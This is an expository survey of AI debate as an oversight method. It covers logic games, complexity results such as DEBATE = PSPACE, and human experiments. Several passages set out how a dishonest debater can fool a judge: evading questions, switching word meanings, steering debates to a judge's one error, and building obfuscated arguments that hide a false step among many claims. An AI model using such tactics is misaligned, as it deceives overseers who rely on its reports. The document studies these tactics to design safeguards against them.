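The statement about the cars and lorries has the form in the last row. Logic alone cannot settle it, so both the statement and its negation have countermodels. A player who presents one of these countermodels is like a critic who shows that the arguments for a claim fail but gives no reason to think the claim is false.

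A countermodel shows that a statement has no proof, whereas a search that has found none after a year leaves open whether one exists. The unfinished branch may be infinite, in which case the search goes on forever without showing that it has failed. No general procedure can decide for every first-order statement whether it is valid.

### Defending a doubt

In *dubitatio*, a game played by medieval logicians, a player called the respondent had to keep treating a statement as doubtful. It was one of the *obligationes*, a family of disputation games that Uckelman (2012), in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*, describes as an early form of interactive logic. In the most common type, *positio*, the respondent instead accepted a statement, often a false one, and then had to answer further questions without contradicting it.

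If the doubtful statement is "the king is in Paris," the respondent cannot grant that the king is in Notre-Dame, because that would imply he is in Paris, or deny that the king is in France, because that would imply he is not in Paris. Some modern scholars have considered *dubitatio* a trivial variant of *positio*. *The Art of Doubting in Obligationes Parisienses* disputes this, based on a thirteenth-century treatise whose rules produce a rather peculiar kind of dialogue.

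Successfully defending a statement in *positio* does not prove it, because a respondent can consistently defend something false. Defending it is more like describing a possible situation in which the statement holds. A respondent in *dubitatio* needs two such situations, one where the king is in Paris and one where he is not, which correspond to the two countermodels in the last row of the table. A debater who claims that a question is too deep to settle must similarly show that neither answer can be established in the moves available.

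### Games where both players try to prove something

*Symmetric dialogue games in the proof theory of linear logic* (Delande, 2009) compares the proponent in Lorenzen's games to a student taking an exam and the opponent to the examiner. The examiner can expose gaps in the student's answers without proving anything. In 2006, Dale Miller and Alexis Saurin had proposed a more symmetric game in which both players follow the same rules and try to prove opposite statements, so a winning strategy for either player gives a proof.

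Their original game covered a small part of linear logic, in which "and" and "or" work as in Hintikka's games. That game is determined, so if A has no proof, "not A" has one. Delande, Miller and Saurin then extended the approach to a larger part of linear logic called MALL, where sometimes neither A nor "not A" has a proof.

Their example uses a formula called 1, which has a one-step proof. The step is allowed only if nothing else remains to be proved. A proof of 1 ⅋ 1 must handle two copies of 1 together. The player cannot take the step for one copy while the other remains, and linear logic does not let the player discard a copy, so 1 ⅋ 1 has no proof. Its negation, ⊥ ⊗ ⊥, has no proof either, because it requires two separate proofs of ⊥, the negation of 1, and ⊥ has no proof.

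The game for MALL therefore has to allow ties. When one player gets stuck, play continues, because the other player may get stuck too. The stuck player can use a special move called *daimon* to give up the chance of winning but keep challenging the other's proof. Delande and colleagues point out that no determined game could capture all of MALL, because either A or "not A" would then always have a proof.

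Lorenzen's game always has a winner, but the opponent's win shows only that the thesis is not valid. In the symmetric game, a win for either player proves something, but sometimes neither can win. A judge who always names a winner in an AI debate and accepts the winner's answer as established assumes that the debaters can establish one answer or the other for every question. This assumption is false even in MALL, a small, precisely defined logic.

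### When failure counts as denial

A passenger reads a timetable that lists trains from Leeds to York at 9:00 and 11:00, and concludes that there is no train at 10:00. The two listed trains do not rule out a third, so the passenger is assuming that the timetable is complete.

Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) turned this kind of reasoning into a rule for databases. A program may conclude "not P" if every possible attempt to prove P fails. To answer the question about 10:00, the program compares that time with each entry, finds no match and answers no.

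Clark justified the rule by adding the missing assumption to the database. The original database means "there is a train at a given time *if* that time is 9:00 or 11:00." The completed database replaces "if" with "if and only if" and states that different names, such as 10:00 and 11:00, refer to different things. It then follows by ordinary logic that no train leaves at 10:00. Clark showed that every denial the rule produces follows from the completed database. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for databases built from simple "if" statements. For these databases, the rule can produce every denial of a specific fact that follows from the completed database.

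Completing the database makes failure to prove P equivalent to a proof of "not P," but the two start from different assumptions. The program fails to prove P from the original database, while the proof of "not P" uses the completed one. Someone who doubts that the timetable is complete therefore has no reason to accept "not P."

The search also has to end. If a database contains only the rules "A is connected to B if B is connected to A" and the reverse, a simple program alternates between them forever and never fails. The closed-world assumption treats everything that does not follow from the database as false, even statements on which the search never ends. No general procedure can identify everything that does not follow, so programmers use Clark's weaker rule, which a computer can carry out.

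Some databases cannot be completed consistently. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a single rule, "a holds if a cannot be proved," whose completion is the contradiction "a if and only if not a." The section avoids the problem by allowing only rules that do not refer back to themselves in this way.

New information can also overturn a conclusion drawn from a failure to prove something. If the railway adds a 10:00 train to the timetable, the program has to withdraw its earlier answer, even though every old entry is still correct. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. In classical logic, by contrast, anything that follows from a set of statements still follows when the set grows.

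### Silence in the single-pixel debate

Irving and colleagues described a debate in which a debater's silence counts as an admission. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see, and one of them must argue for the wrong animal. Both can say whatever they like and draw rectangles to show the judge which part of the picture they mean. Each may also reveal only one pixel, and cannot lie about its colour.

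Suppose Alice honestly argues that the image shows a cat, and says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the image shows a dog, replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that spot. The argument continues until they disagree about one pixel and Bob can no longer invent a plausible reply. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

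Irving and colleagues built a website for this game and played it informally. They found lying extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, and the honest debater usually won. They left formal experiments to later work, so these results are weak evidence about how the game would go with determined liars.

One pixel seems very little for a whole photograph, but most of the time nobody needs to reveal it. Alice can simply say that a certain pixel is green. If Bob sees that it is brown, he can reveal it and win. If he does not reveal it, the judge can conclude that it is green. This is negation as failure applied to refutations: the judge infers that there is no refutation because Bob did not produce one. The assumption that plays the part of the complete timetable is that Bob would have revealed the pixel if Alice had lied. Several features of the game support it:

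- The challenge is decisive. Bob cannot fake a pixel, the judge can see its colour, and a debater loses if the other exposes a lie.
- The challenge is cheap. Bob gives up his only pixel, but he has no further use for it once he has won.
- The challenge is available. Bob can see the photograph, still has his pixel and gets a turn after Alice's statement.
- Bob wants to win.

If Bob has already used his pixel, Alice can describe other pixels falsely and he can only contradict her in words, so the judge learns nothing from his failure to reveal one. The same is true if Alice makes the claim in the last statement of the debate, or if Bob has secretly agreed to let her win. If Bob still has a turn left, the judge may have to withdraw the conclusion later, just as the passenger does when the railway adds a train.

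Until Bob uses his pixel, however, it can support any number of Alice's claims. If she describes the colours of 50 pixels and one description is false, he can win by revealing that pixel. Alice could use her own pixel to confirm only one of her 50 claims, which would leave the other 49 unconfirmed and might not win her the debate. The judge therefore cannot conclude that her claims are false just because she did not prove them.

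Bob's silence also concedes only what his pixel could have refuted. If he does not reveal it, he admits that the pixel is green, but he can still maintain that it belongs to a blade of grass. A claim such as "the animal has a cat's expression" may depend on thousands of pixels, none of which would refute it alone, so the judge cannot treat Bob's silence after such a claim as an admission.

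## Proofs for debaters with unlimited computing power

In the single-pixel debate, the judge accepted Alice's claims about the photograph because Bob could have refuted a false one. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, can state precisely when this kind of trust is justified. If the judge is a fast computer program and the debaters have unlimited computing power, a dishonest debater provably has no winning strategy.

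### What a single adviser can prove

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as n² or n³ for a question of n characters. With n = 100, n³ is a million steps, whereas 2^100 is about 10^30, which is out of reach for any computer. Four classes of yes-or-no questions matter for debate:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
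- NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a witness, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions where every "no" has such a witness.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the other three classes.

Suppose a delivery driver asks whether any route through 30 towns is shorter than 1,000 km. This question is in NP, because anyone who sees such a route can check it by adding up the distances. But there are more than 10^30 routes, so a judge cannot try them all. If an AI adviser shows the judge a short route, the answer is certainly yes. If it shows none, the judge has not verified that the answer is no, because the adviser may have failed to find a short route or may have withheld one.

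### Why a second debater changes this

A railway wants to know whether it has a staff roster that covers every route whichever ten of its 200 trains break down. Alice argues that it has, and Bob argues that it has not. Alice presents a roster, Bob names ten trains, and the judge checks whether the roster still covers every route without them. Alice has a winning strategy if this statement is true:

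- There is a roster x such that for every set of breakdowns y, x copes with y.

Its negation is:

- For every roster x there is a set of breakdowns y such that x does not cope with y.

The negation is true exactly when Bob has a winning strategy. Negating the statement swaps "there is" and "for every," so the negation describes the same game from Bob's side. A "no" is then the same kind of claim as a "yes," that one debater can win whatever the other does. The game is determined, meaning that one debater or the other must have a winning strategy. Denying that Bob's opponent has one is therefore equivalent to saying that Bob does.

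The judge could not have checked either answer without the debaters. Ten of the 200 trains can break down in more than 10^16 combinations, and there are many possible rosters. In the debate, the judge checks one roster against one combination.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues set out the progression, in which each class also corresponds to a way of training AI systems:

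| Moves before the judge decides | Form of the question | Class | Corresponding training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The judge answers alone | P | Learning from correct examples |
| One | There is an x... | NP | Reinforcement learning from a judge's approval |
| Two | There is an x such that for every y... | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | "There is" and "for every" keep alternating | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

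### Debate decides exactly the questions in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer. Their two-line proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has the alternating form in the last row of the table. A more direct argument shows what the debaters would do.

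Take a program that answers the question using m bits of memory. The memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so the program must stop within 2^m steps, since otherwise it would return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. With 100 bits, that could still be 10^30 steps, far too many for the judge to follow. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice states the program's final answer and writes down what its memory contains halfway through the run.
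2. Bob says which half of the run contains an error.
3. Alice writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on.
4. After m rounds, they disagree about a single step of the program, which the judge checks.

If Alice's answer is right, she can report the true memory every time, and the last step will be correct whichever halves Bob chooses. If her answer is wrong, at least one half of the run must contain an error, because two correct halves would make a correct run. Bob chooses a half that contains an error. The same is true in every later round, so the debate ends at a false step and Alice loses.

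Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program can work out who wins any debate of this kind by backward induction, keeping only one line of play in memory at a time. This is what the slogan "DEBATE = PSPACE" means.

The mathematics is older than AI debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits Chandra and colleagues (1981) with first asking what competing, all-powerful provers can prove to a polynomial-time judge, and Feige and Kilian (1997) with stronger results. Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict the debaters.

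The halving argument also requires each step to have only one correct result. In a simulation with random noise, such as a weather forecast, a dishonest Alice could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, and left the problem open.

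### Counting primes with a judge who checks one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of how many prime numbers are below 2^n. A judge can quickly check whether one number is prime but cannot check all of them. Even the fastest counting algorithm they knew of takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

With n = 4, the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The answer is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where her number is wrong.

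| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | How Alice splits her claim | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the claim above it, then tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but the numbers have to add up, so at least one half always contains an error. If she had claimed six and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no winning reply.

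For the primes below 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

### Why "the liar cannot win" is enough here

In this setting, if a dishonest debater has no winning strategy, we can infer that the winning answer is correct. The game is determined, so the honest debater must have a winning strategy and will win by using it. This reasoning assumes optimal play, a correct judge, a debate that is long enough but finite, and perfect information. The prime debate shows what happens when each assumption is dropped.

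Optimal play matters because Bob can lose a game he could have won. If he answers Alice's first split by picking 0 to 7, where her count of four is correct, she can defend it to the end and win with a false total. Only the honest side has to play perfectly. If it does, it wins against any opponent, whether the honest side is Bob challenging a false total or Alice claiming the correct total of six. But the judge does not know in advance which of them is honest, so both need to be able to play perfectly. In a game with 100 rounds, Bob would have to know how many primes there are in enormous ranges. A debater with limited computing power may know that a total is wrong without being able to find the error.

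The judge has to be right about every number on which the debate could end. Suppose the judge believes that 15 is prime but is right about the other fifteen numbers. Alice can now claim seven primes and always put the extra one at 15, and Bob loses whichever halves he picks. An honest Alice who claims six also loses, because Bob can steer the debate to 15. The winning answer is therefore seven, the number of primes according to the judge's own beliefs. A judge who makes only one mistake in a million could be just as easy to exploit, since a debater who knows about the mistake can lead every debate to it.

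The length of a debate matters because the claims have to become small enough to check. If a debate about the primes below 2^100 stopped after 50 rounds, the disputed range would still contain 2^50 numbers, and the judge would have to declare a default winner. A debate with no end might never narrow the dispute to a single number.

Finally, Bob has to see Alice's split before he chooses, as the honest debater in the game about the accounts had to hear the argument before opening a page. If he had to choose 8 to 15 in advance, Alice would put the error in the other half by claiming that there are five primes from 0 to 7.

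Of these assumptions, Irving and colleagues worry most about the one concerning the judge when the judge is human. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge already accepts. In another of their examples, Alice claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is a lemma on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one logical step, full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge may still be able to check the form of the step, and Alice cannot switch to another lemma because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Whether people can judge such disputes reliably is an empirical question. The theorem itself holds even for a judge who can keep only a few statements in mind at once and cannot follow the whole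 debate.

### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge might still have to read a very long transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that the judge can read and still always reach a correct verdict.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Imagine a computation as a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice argues that the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1:

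1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate where he says her values are wrong. If she has admitted that the final output is 1, he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log s bits (logarithms here are to base 2), and then three of Alice's bits, namely the output of that gate and its two inputs.

If Alice is lying about the final output, there is a first gate where her value is wrong. The inputs to that gate are right but its output does not follow from them, so Bob always has a gate to point to. If she is telling the truth, every gate he might choose is correct. The judge therefore needs at most log s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. For a billion gates, that is 30 + 3 = 33 bits.

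Another protocol in the paper is almost the same as Hintikka's game. The debaters start at the final output and work back through the circuit, with one of them choosing an input at each AND gate and the other at each OR gate, until they reach a bit of the question itself. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one more at the end. That is fewer bits than in cross-examination when the circuit is shallow, but cross-examination is better when the circuit has many levels but not many gates.

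The paper's main theorem applies cross-examination to the judge's computation. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error if there is one. The computation's size is polynomial in the question's length n, so the logarithm of its size is at most a constant times log n, written O(log n). Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the program may also use a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on n.

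No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^k different bits they could end up reading. If the answer may depend on any of the question's n bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so k must be at least about log n. Letting the judge choose at random and make mistakes up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

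Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit question, for which they say the judge needs to read only around 20 bits. That is roughly the minimum. If the judge's circuit had n² gates, the formula would give about 43 bits, which is still very few.

Only the judge's work is reduced. Alice still has to write out a billion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. As in the single-pixel debate, the judge accepts everything Bob doesn't dispute, so the 33 bits are enough only if Bob can find any error and wants to win, as the theorem assumes.

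### When the debaters can only reveal facts

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a game with weaker rules, in which optimal play can lead to a wrong answer. They call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct in every equilibrium. In their simplest model, both debaters know all the facts about the world and cannot lie about them, and each argument reveals one fact. Each side makes one argument per round. After N rounds, the judge calculates how likely each answer is given the revealed facts, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief does better.

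If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the result can be as wrong as possible.

For instance, suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its bolts are sound, and the debate lasts ten rounds. All 11 are sound, but the judge initially gives each bolt only a 1% chance of being sound. The honest debater reveals ten sound bolts while the opponent discusses something irrelevant. One bolt remains unrevealed, so the judge ends up 99% sure that the bridge is unsafe. Debaters who foresee this would both answer "almost certainly unsafe" from the start, because that answer wins. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

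They describe two other kinds of difficult question. In an unstable debate, the verdict can change until the end. If the question is whether the number of sound bolts is odd, each newly revealed sound bolt reverses the judge's opinion. The judge is confident every time because further sound bolts seem unlikely. The last speaker may therefore decide the result. In a debate with distracting evidence, the dishonest debater reveals an alarming crack, and the honest debater must use a round to reveal the steel plate that makes it harmless. Some distractions take several rounds to explain away, and a dishonest debater with enough of them can use up the whole debate.

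Some questions are easier, such as those where the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like different people's answers to a questionnaire. The weights of the facts then add up, and the order of the arguments does not matter. The judge can stop early once the losing side's remaining arguments are too weak to change the result. Kovařík and Carey also show that if later facts matter less and less in a known way, the error shrinks as the debate gets longer. In their example, it is at most 1/8 of its original bound after nine rounds and 1/1,024 after 100.

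These failures are consistent with the PSPACE theorem, which assumes different rules. In the prime debate, Alice can claim that there are four primes between 0 and 7 without listing them, and Bob must challenge the claim or let it stand. That rule would settle the bridge question in one exchange. Alice says that all 11 bolts are sound, and Bob must name a bad one for the judge to inspect. He has none, so she wins. The judge in the model cannot reason like this because it ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal, so it learns nothing from Bob's failure to reveal a bad bolt. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate and suggest adding them to the model.

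### Can a losing debater always find another reply?

In the PSPACE proof, the debate ends with a fact that the judge can check. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski considers debates that may never reach such a fact, because the judge is fallible and almost any argument has a convincing-sounding reply. In one of his examples, a person is supposed to check the length of a delivery route but approves it without checking whenever the AI describes it as "democratic" or "peaceful." Demski assumes that people can correct such errors once somebody explains them, so every dishonest argument has a good rebuttal. But an honest argument may also have a false rebuttal that persuades the judge.

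A debater who is losing a zero-sum debate has no reason to stop arguing. It can invent a rebuttal, the opponent can refute it, and the judge can change sides each time until someone has the last word. Demski argues that a 50% chance of having the last word is better than certain defeat, so a debater that has run out of honest arguments will start using dishonest ones. Demski also finds it strange that the judge in the PSPACE game accepts claims about huge computations until someone refutes them. A judge who weighed each claim on its merits could only decide problems in NP, and the later rounds of debate would serve to correct the judge's mistakes.

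To discourage endless rebuttals, Demski proposes scoring each argument separately. A debater gets +1 for an argument that seems to defeat the previous one, and the opponent gets −2. A debater loses no points for conceding. Suppose someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The judge agrees, so the scores are −2 and +1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The judge agrees again, which brings both scores to −1, and the second AI concedes.

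The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate may stop at any moment. Suppose a debater makes a false rebuttal that the opponent will refute if there is time, and the debate ends before the opponent can do so with probability p. If the reward and penalty are both 1, the debater gains 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, so the false rebuttal always raises the debater's expected score. With a penalty of 2, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is a loss if p is less than 1/2.

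Vojtěch Kovařík had argued in an earlier post that the scoring must stay zero-sum. In an example that Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion means a draw, but may do better to say nothing if it means that both debaters lose.

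In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection to Demski's argument. A losing debater may want to keep going, but it will not necessarily win. If every line of argument ends within the length of the debate, the honest debater eventually makes a point that has no convincing false reply. Honesty then always wins, even with zero-sum scoring, and is the only equilibrium. If every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones.

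Shah also pointed out that the larger penalty can lead the honest debater to let a lie stand. If an honest rebuttal has a probability r of meeting a convincing false reply, its average score is 1 − 2r, so the honest debater does better to concede when r is above 1/2. Demski accepted this and added a note acknowledging that the post gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. Demski still thought that false replies might be harder to find than true ones during training, even if they always exist.

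Shah's reply seems right, but it requires arguments to run out in time, which is a strong condition. The prime debate meets it by design, since each claim covers half as many numbers as the one before and the last covers only one. Nobody has proved that debates in ordinary language meet it. Irving and colleagues suggest a partial test: ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If that opinion still swings to the latest speaker at the end, the debate is not working. Kovařík and Carey propose swapping the order of the speakers and seeing whether the result changes much. Either test would detect the problem in the debate about whether the number of sound bolts is odd, but not in the debate about whether the bridge is safe, because there the judge is confident and wrong throughout, whoever speaks last.

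## Human experiments that searched for dishonest ways to win

In the proofs about debate, the judge is a computer program. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI tried debate with people instead. The debaters who defended wrong answers looked for any way to win, and whenever they found one, the team changed the rules to stop it. This worked several times, but it failed for long, wrong arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find.

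### How the debates worked

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist could earn the money with lazy and incorrect answers. If certain rules made it worthwhile for the physicist to be right, similar rules might help train an AI system that knows more physics than its judges.

Each debate had two debaters who understood the question well and a judge who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because the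 ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that amount.)

A question was useful only if attentive judges would get it wrong and the debaters knew the right answer and understood why it was right. A question about slinky springs failed this test because the debaters could not find a convincing explanation for the spring's behavior, which videos showed clearly.

At first the debaters wrote free text, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges hired through an online marketplace. These judges rushed. The team then used careful judges who could question the debaters, but the debates were still unreliable even when the judges spent about an hour on them. The team had planned to measure small improvements over judges who had seen no debate, but it replaced that plan with a higher target, which was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.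 Later it screened online judges, accepting only those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

A positive result would have been a set of rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious strategies anyone could find. The team planned to offer bounties and invite outsiders to attack any rules that seemed to work. A negative result would ideally have explained why debate cannot work for some class of questions, but a single question with a reliably winning dishonest strategy would also have counted. The team recognised that even a positive result might not apply to superhuman debaters.

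### Tricks that a new rule could stop

The dishonest debaters' first trick was to evade questions. In a free-text debate about an iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice varied in density. The other pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and object to each other's. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both debaters write at the same time, and each has to build a case as well as attack one, so the dishonest debater cannot win just by setting the terms of the discussion.

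This made a different trick possible. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes arguments in which every claim is correct but the whole is misleading. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, and none was false. The team therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims support when taken together, and the honest debater can now dispute that instead of a single claim.

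Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill over. If it includes the air, the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch.

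With AI debaters, the rules can require saving a copy of a debater as soon as it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which claim is now under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If it consistently answers "only the ice," the honest debater disputes the step from displacement to spilling. If it consistently includes the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

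Because a person can't be copied, one substitute is to have a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answer for the debater. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. But this result, like the PSPACE theorem, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might make training unstable, since it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies.

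If the rules let a randomly chosen debater decide which claim the next round is about, the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets the choice, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. Debate is useless if a dishonest debater can always force a draw this way, even if it never wins.

The team made debaters give up a small part of their score to make the choice. Barnes explained the reasoning in an interview with Filan (2021). An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, expose the mistake and win the points back. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument has no mistake to find, so it loses the points.

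Some claims are uncertain, so debaters need to be able to give probabilities. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins whenever the event happens, which is 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. When the event happens, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. When it does not, the dishonest debater loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. It loses about 0.09 on average, so exaggerating no longer helps it. A related rule lets a debater say that two claims cannot both be true even if it does not know which is false.

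### Obfuscated arguments

The payment rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes found a case where this failed while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The dishonest side could argue as follows:

1. Where water flows faster, its pressure is lower. This is Bernoulli's principle, which holds when no energy is lost.
2. According to this principle, the pressure is higher in one of the two pipes.
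3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. Therefore that pipe squirts farther.

Barnes believed that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The argument therefore had to contain a mistake, but Barnes could not say where. A judge might have found the perpetual motion point more convincing, but the rules are meant to let the judge decide a debate on one small claim instead of weighing two large arguments on an unfamiliar subject.

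Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is too large for either of them to find the few flawed steps. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their recipe for building one starts with a sub-claim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way, and so on. The debater does not need to know which of these claims are false.

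Formal logic gives an exact version. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and claims both "A" and "if A, then F." Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Barnes and Christiano show how to keep splitting claims so that a true claim always produces two true ones and a false claim produces one of each. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of the 1,024 final claims is false. An honest debater who has to guess which claim to challenge in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

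A debate about counting primes can fail in a similar way. Suppose both debaters know how many primes there are in a huge range but can only estimate the numbers in its parts. The dishonest debater claims eight more than there are and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. The honest debater has the same estimates, so it has to guess which half to challenge. Each round halves the expected excess in the disputed range, so after ten rounds it averages 8/1,024, less than a hundredth of a prime. If the estimates are good, the claim that the judge finally checks is probably correct, even though the original total was wrong.

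### Knowing that a factor exists without finding it

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has made public.

A calculation can show that a number has smaller factors without revealing them. For example, if an odd number n is prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can quickly run this test on a number with 617 digits.

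Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater presents a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims there is no such factor below X and none above it.

The honest debater can answer this first split, because one of the two primes is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is larger. But when the dishonest debater next divides the range below the square root, neither debater knows which half contains the smaller prime. An honest debater who could pick the correct half every time would find that prime in about 1,024 rounds and so factor RSA-2048.

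The example depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. Recent work has made smaller numbers easier to factor. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which were found with Anthropic's model Claude. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) still considered RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit keys remained secure.

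The difficulty of factoring RSA-2048 became less certain in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA was affected. On the public evidence, factoring RSA-2048 is still hard. Obfuscated arguments do not depend on this, since the recipe for them works with any claims whose truth the debaters cannot determine.

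### When finding no mistake is evidence

The dishonest debater can respond as the honest one does, by saying that the proof about the primality test contains a mistake but that the debater cannot find it. The judge then has two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake without identifying the wrong step.

But the proof about the test is fairly short. A capable opponent would probably find a mistake if there were one, so finding none is good evidence that the proof is correct. Finding the mistake in the argument about ranges would require factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater would fail even though the mistake is there, so the judge learns nothing from its failure. Bob's silence in the single-pixel debate was informative because he could easily have exposed a lie.

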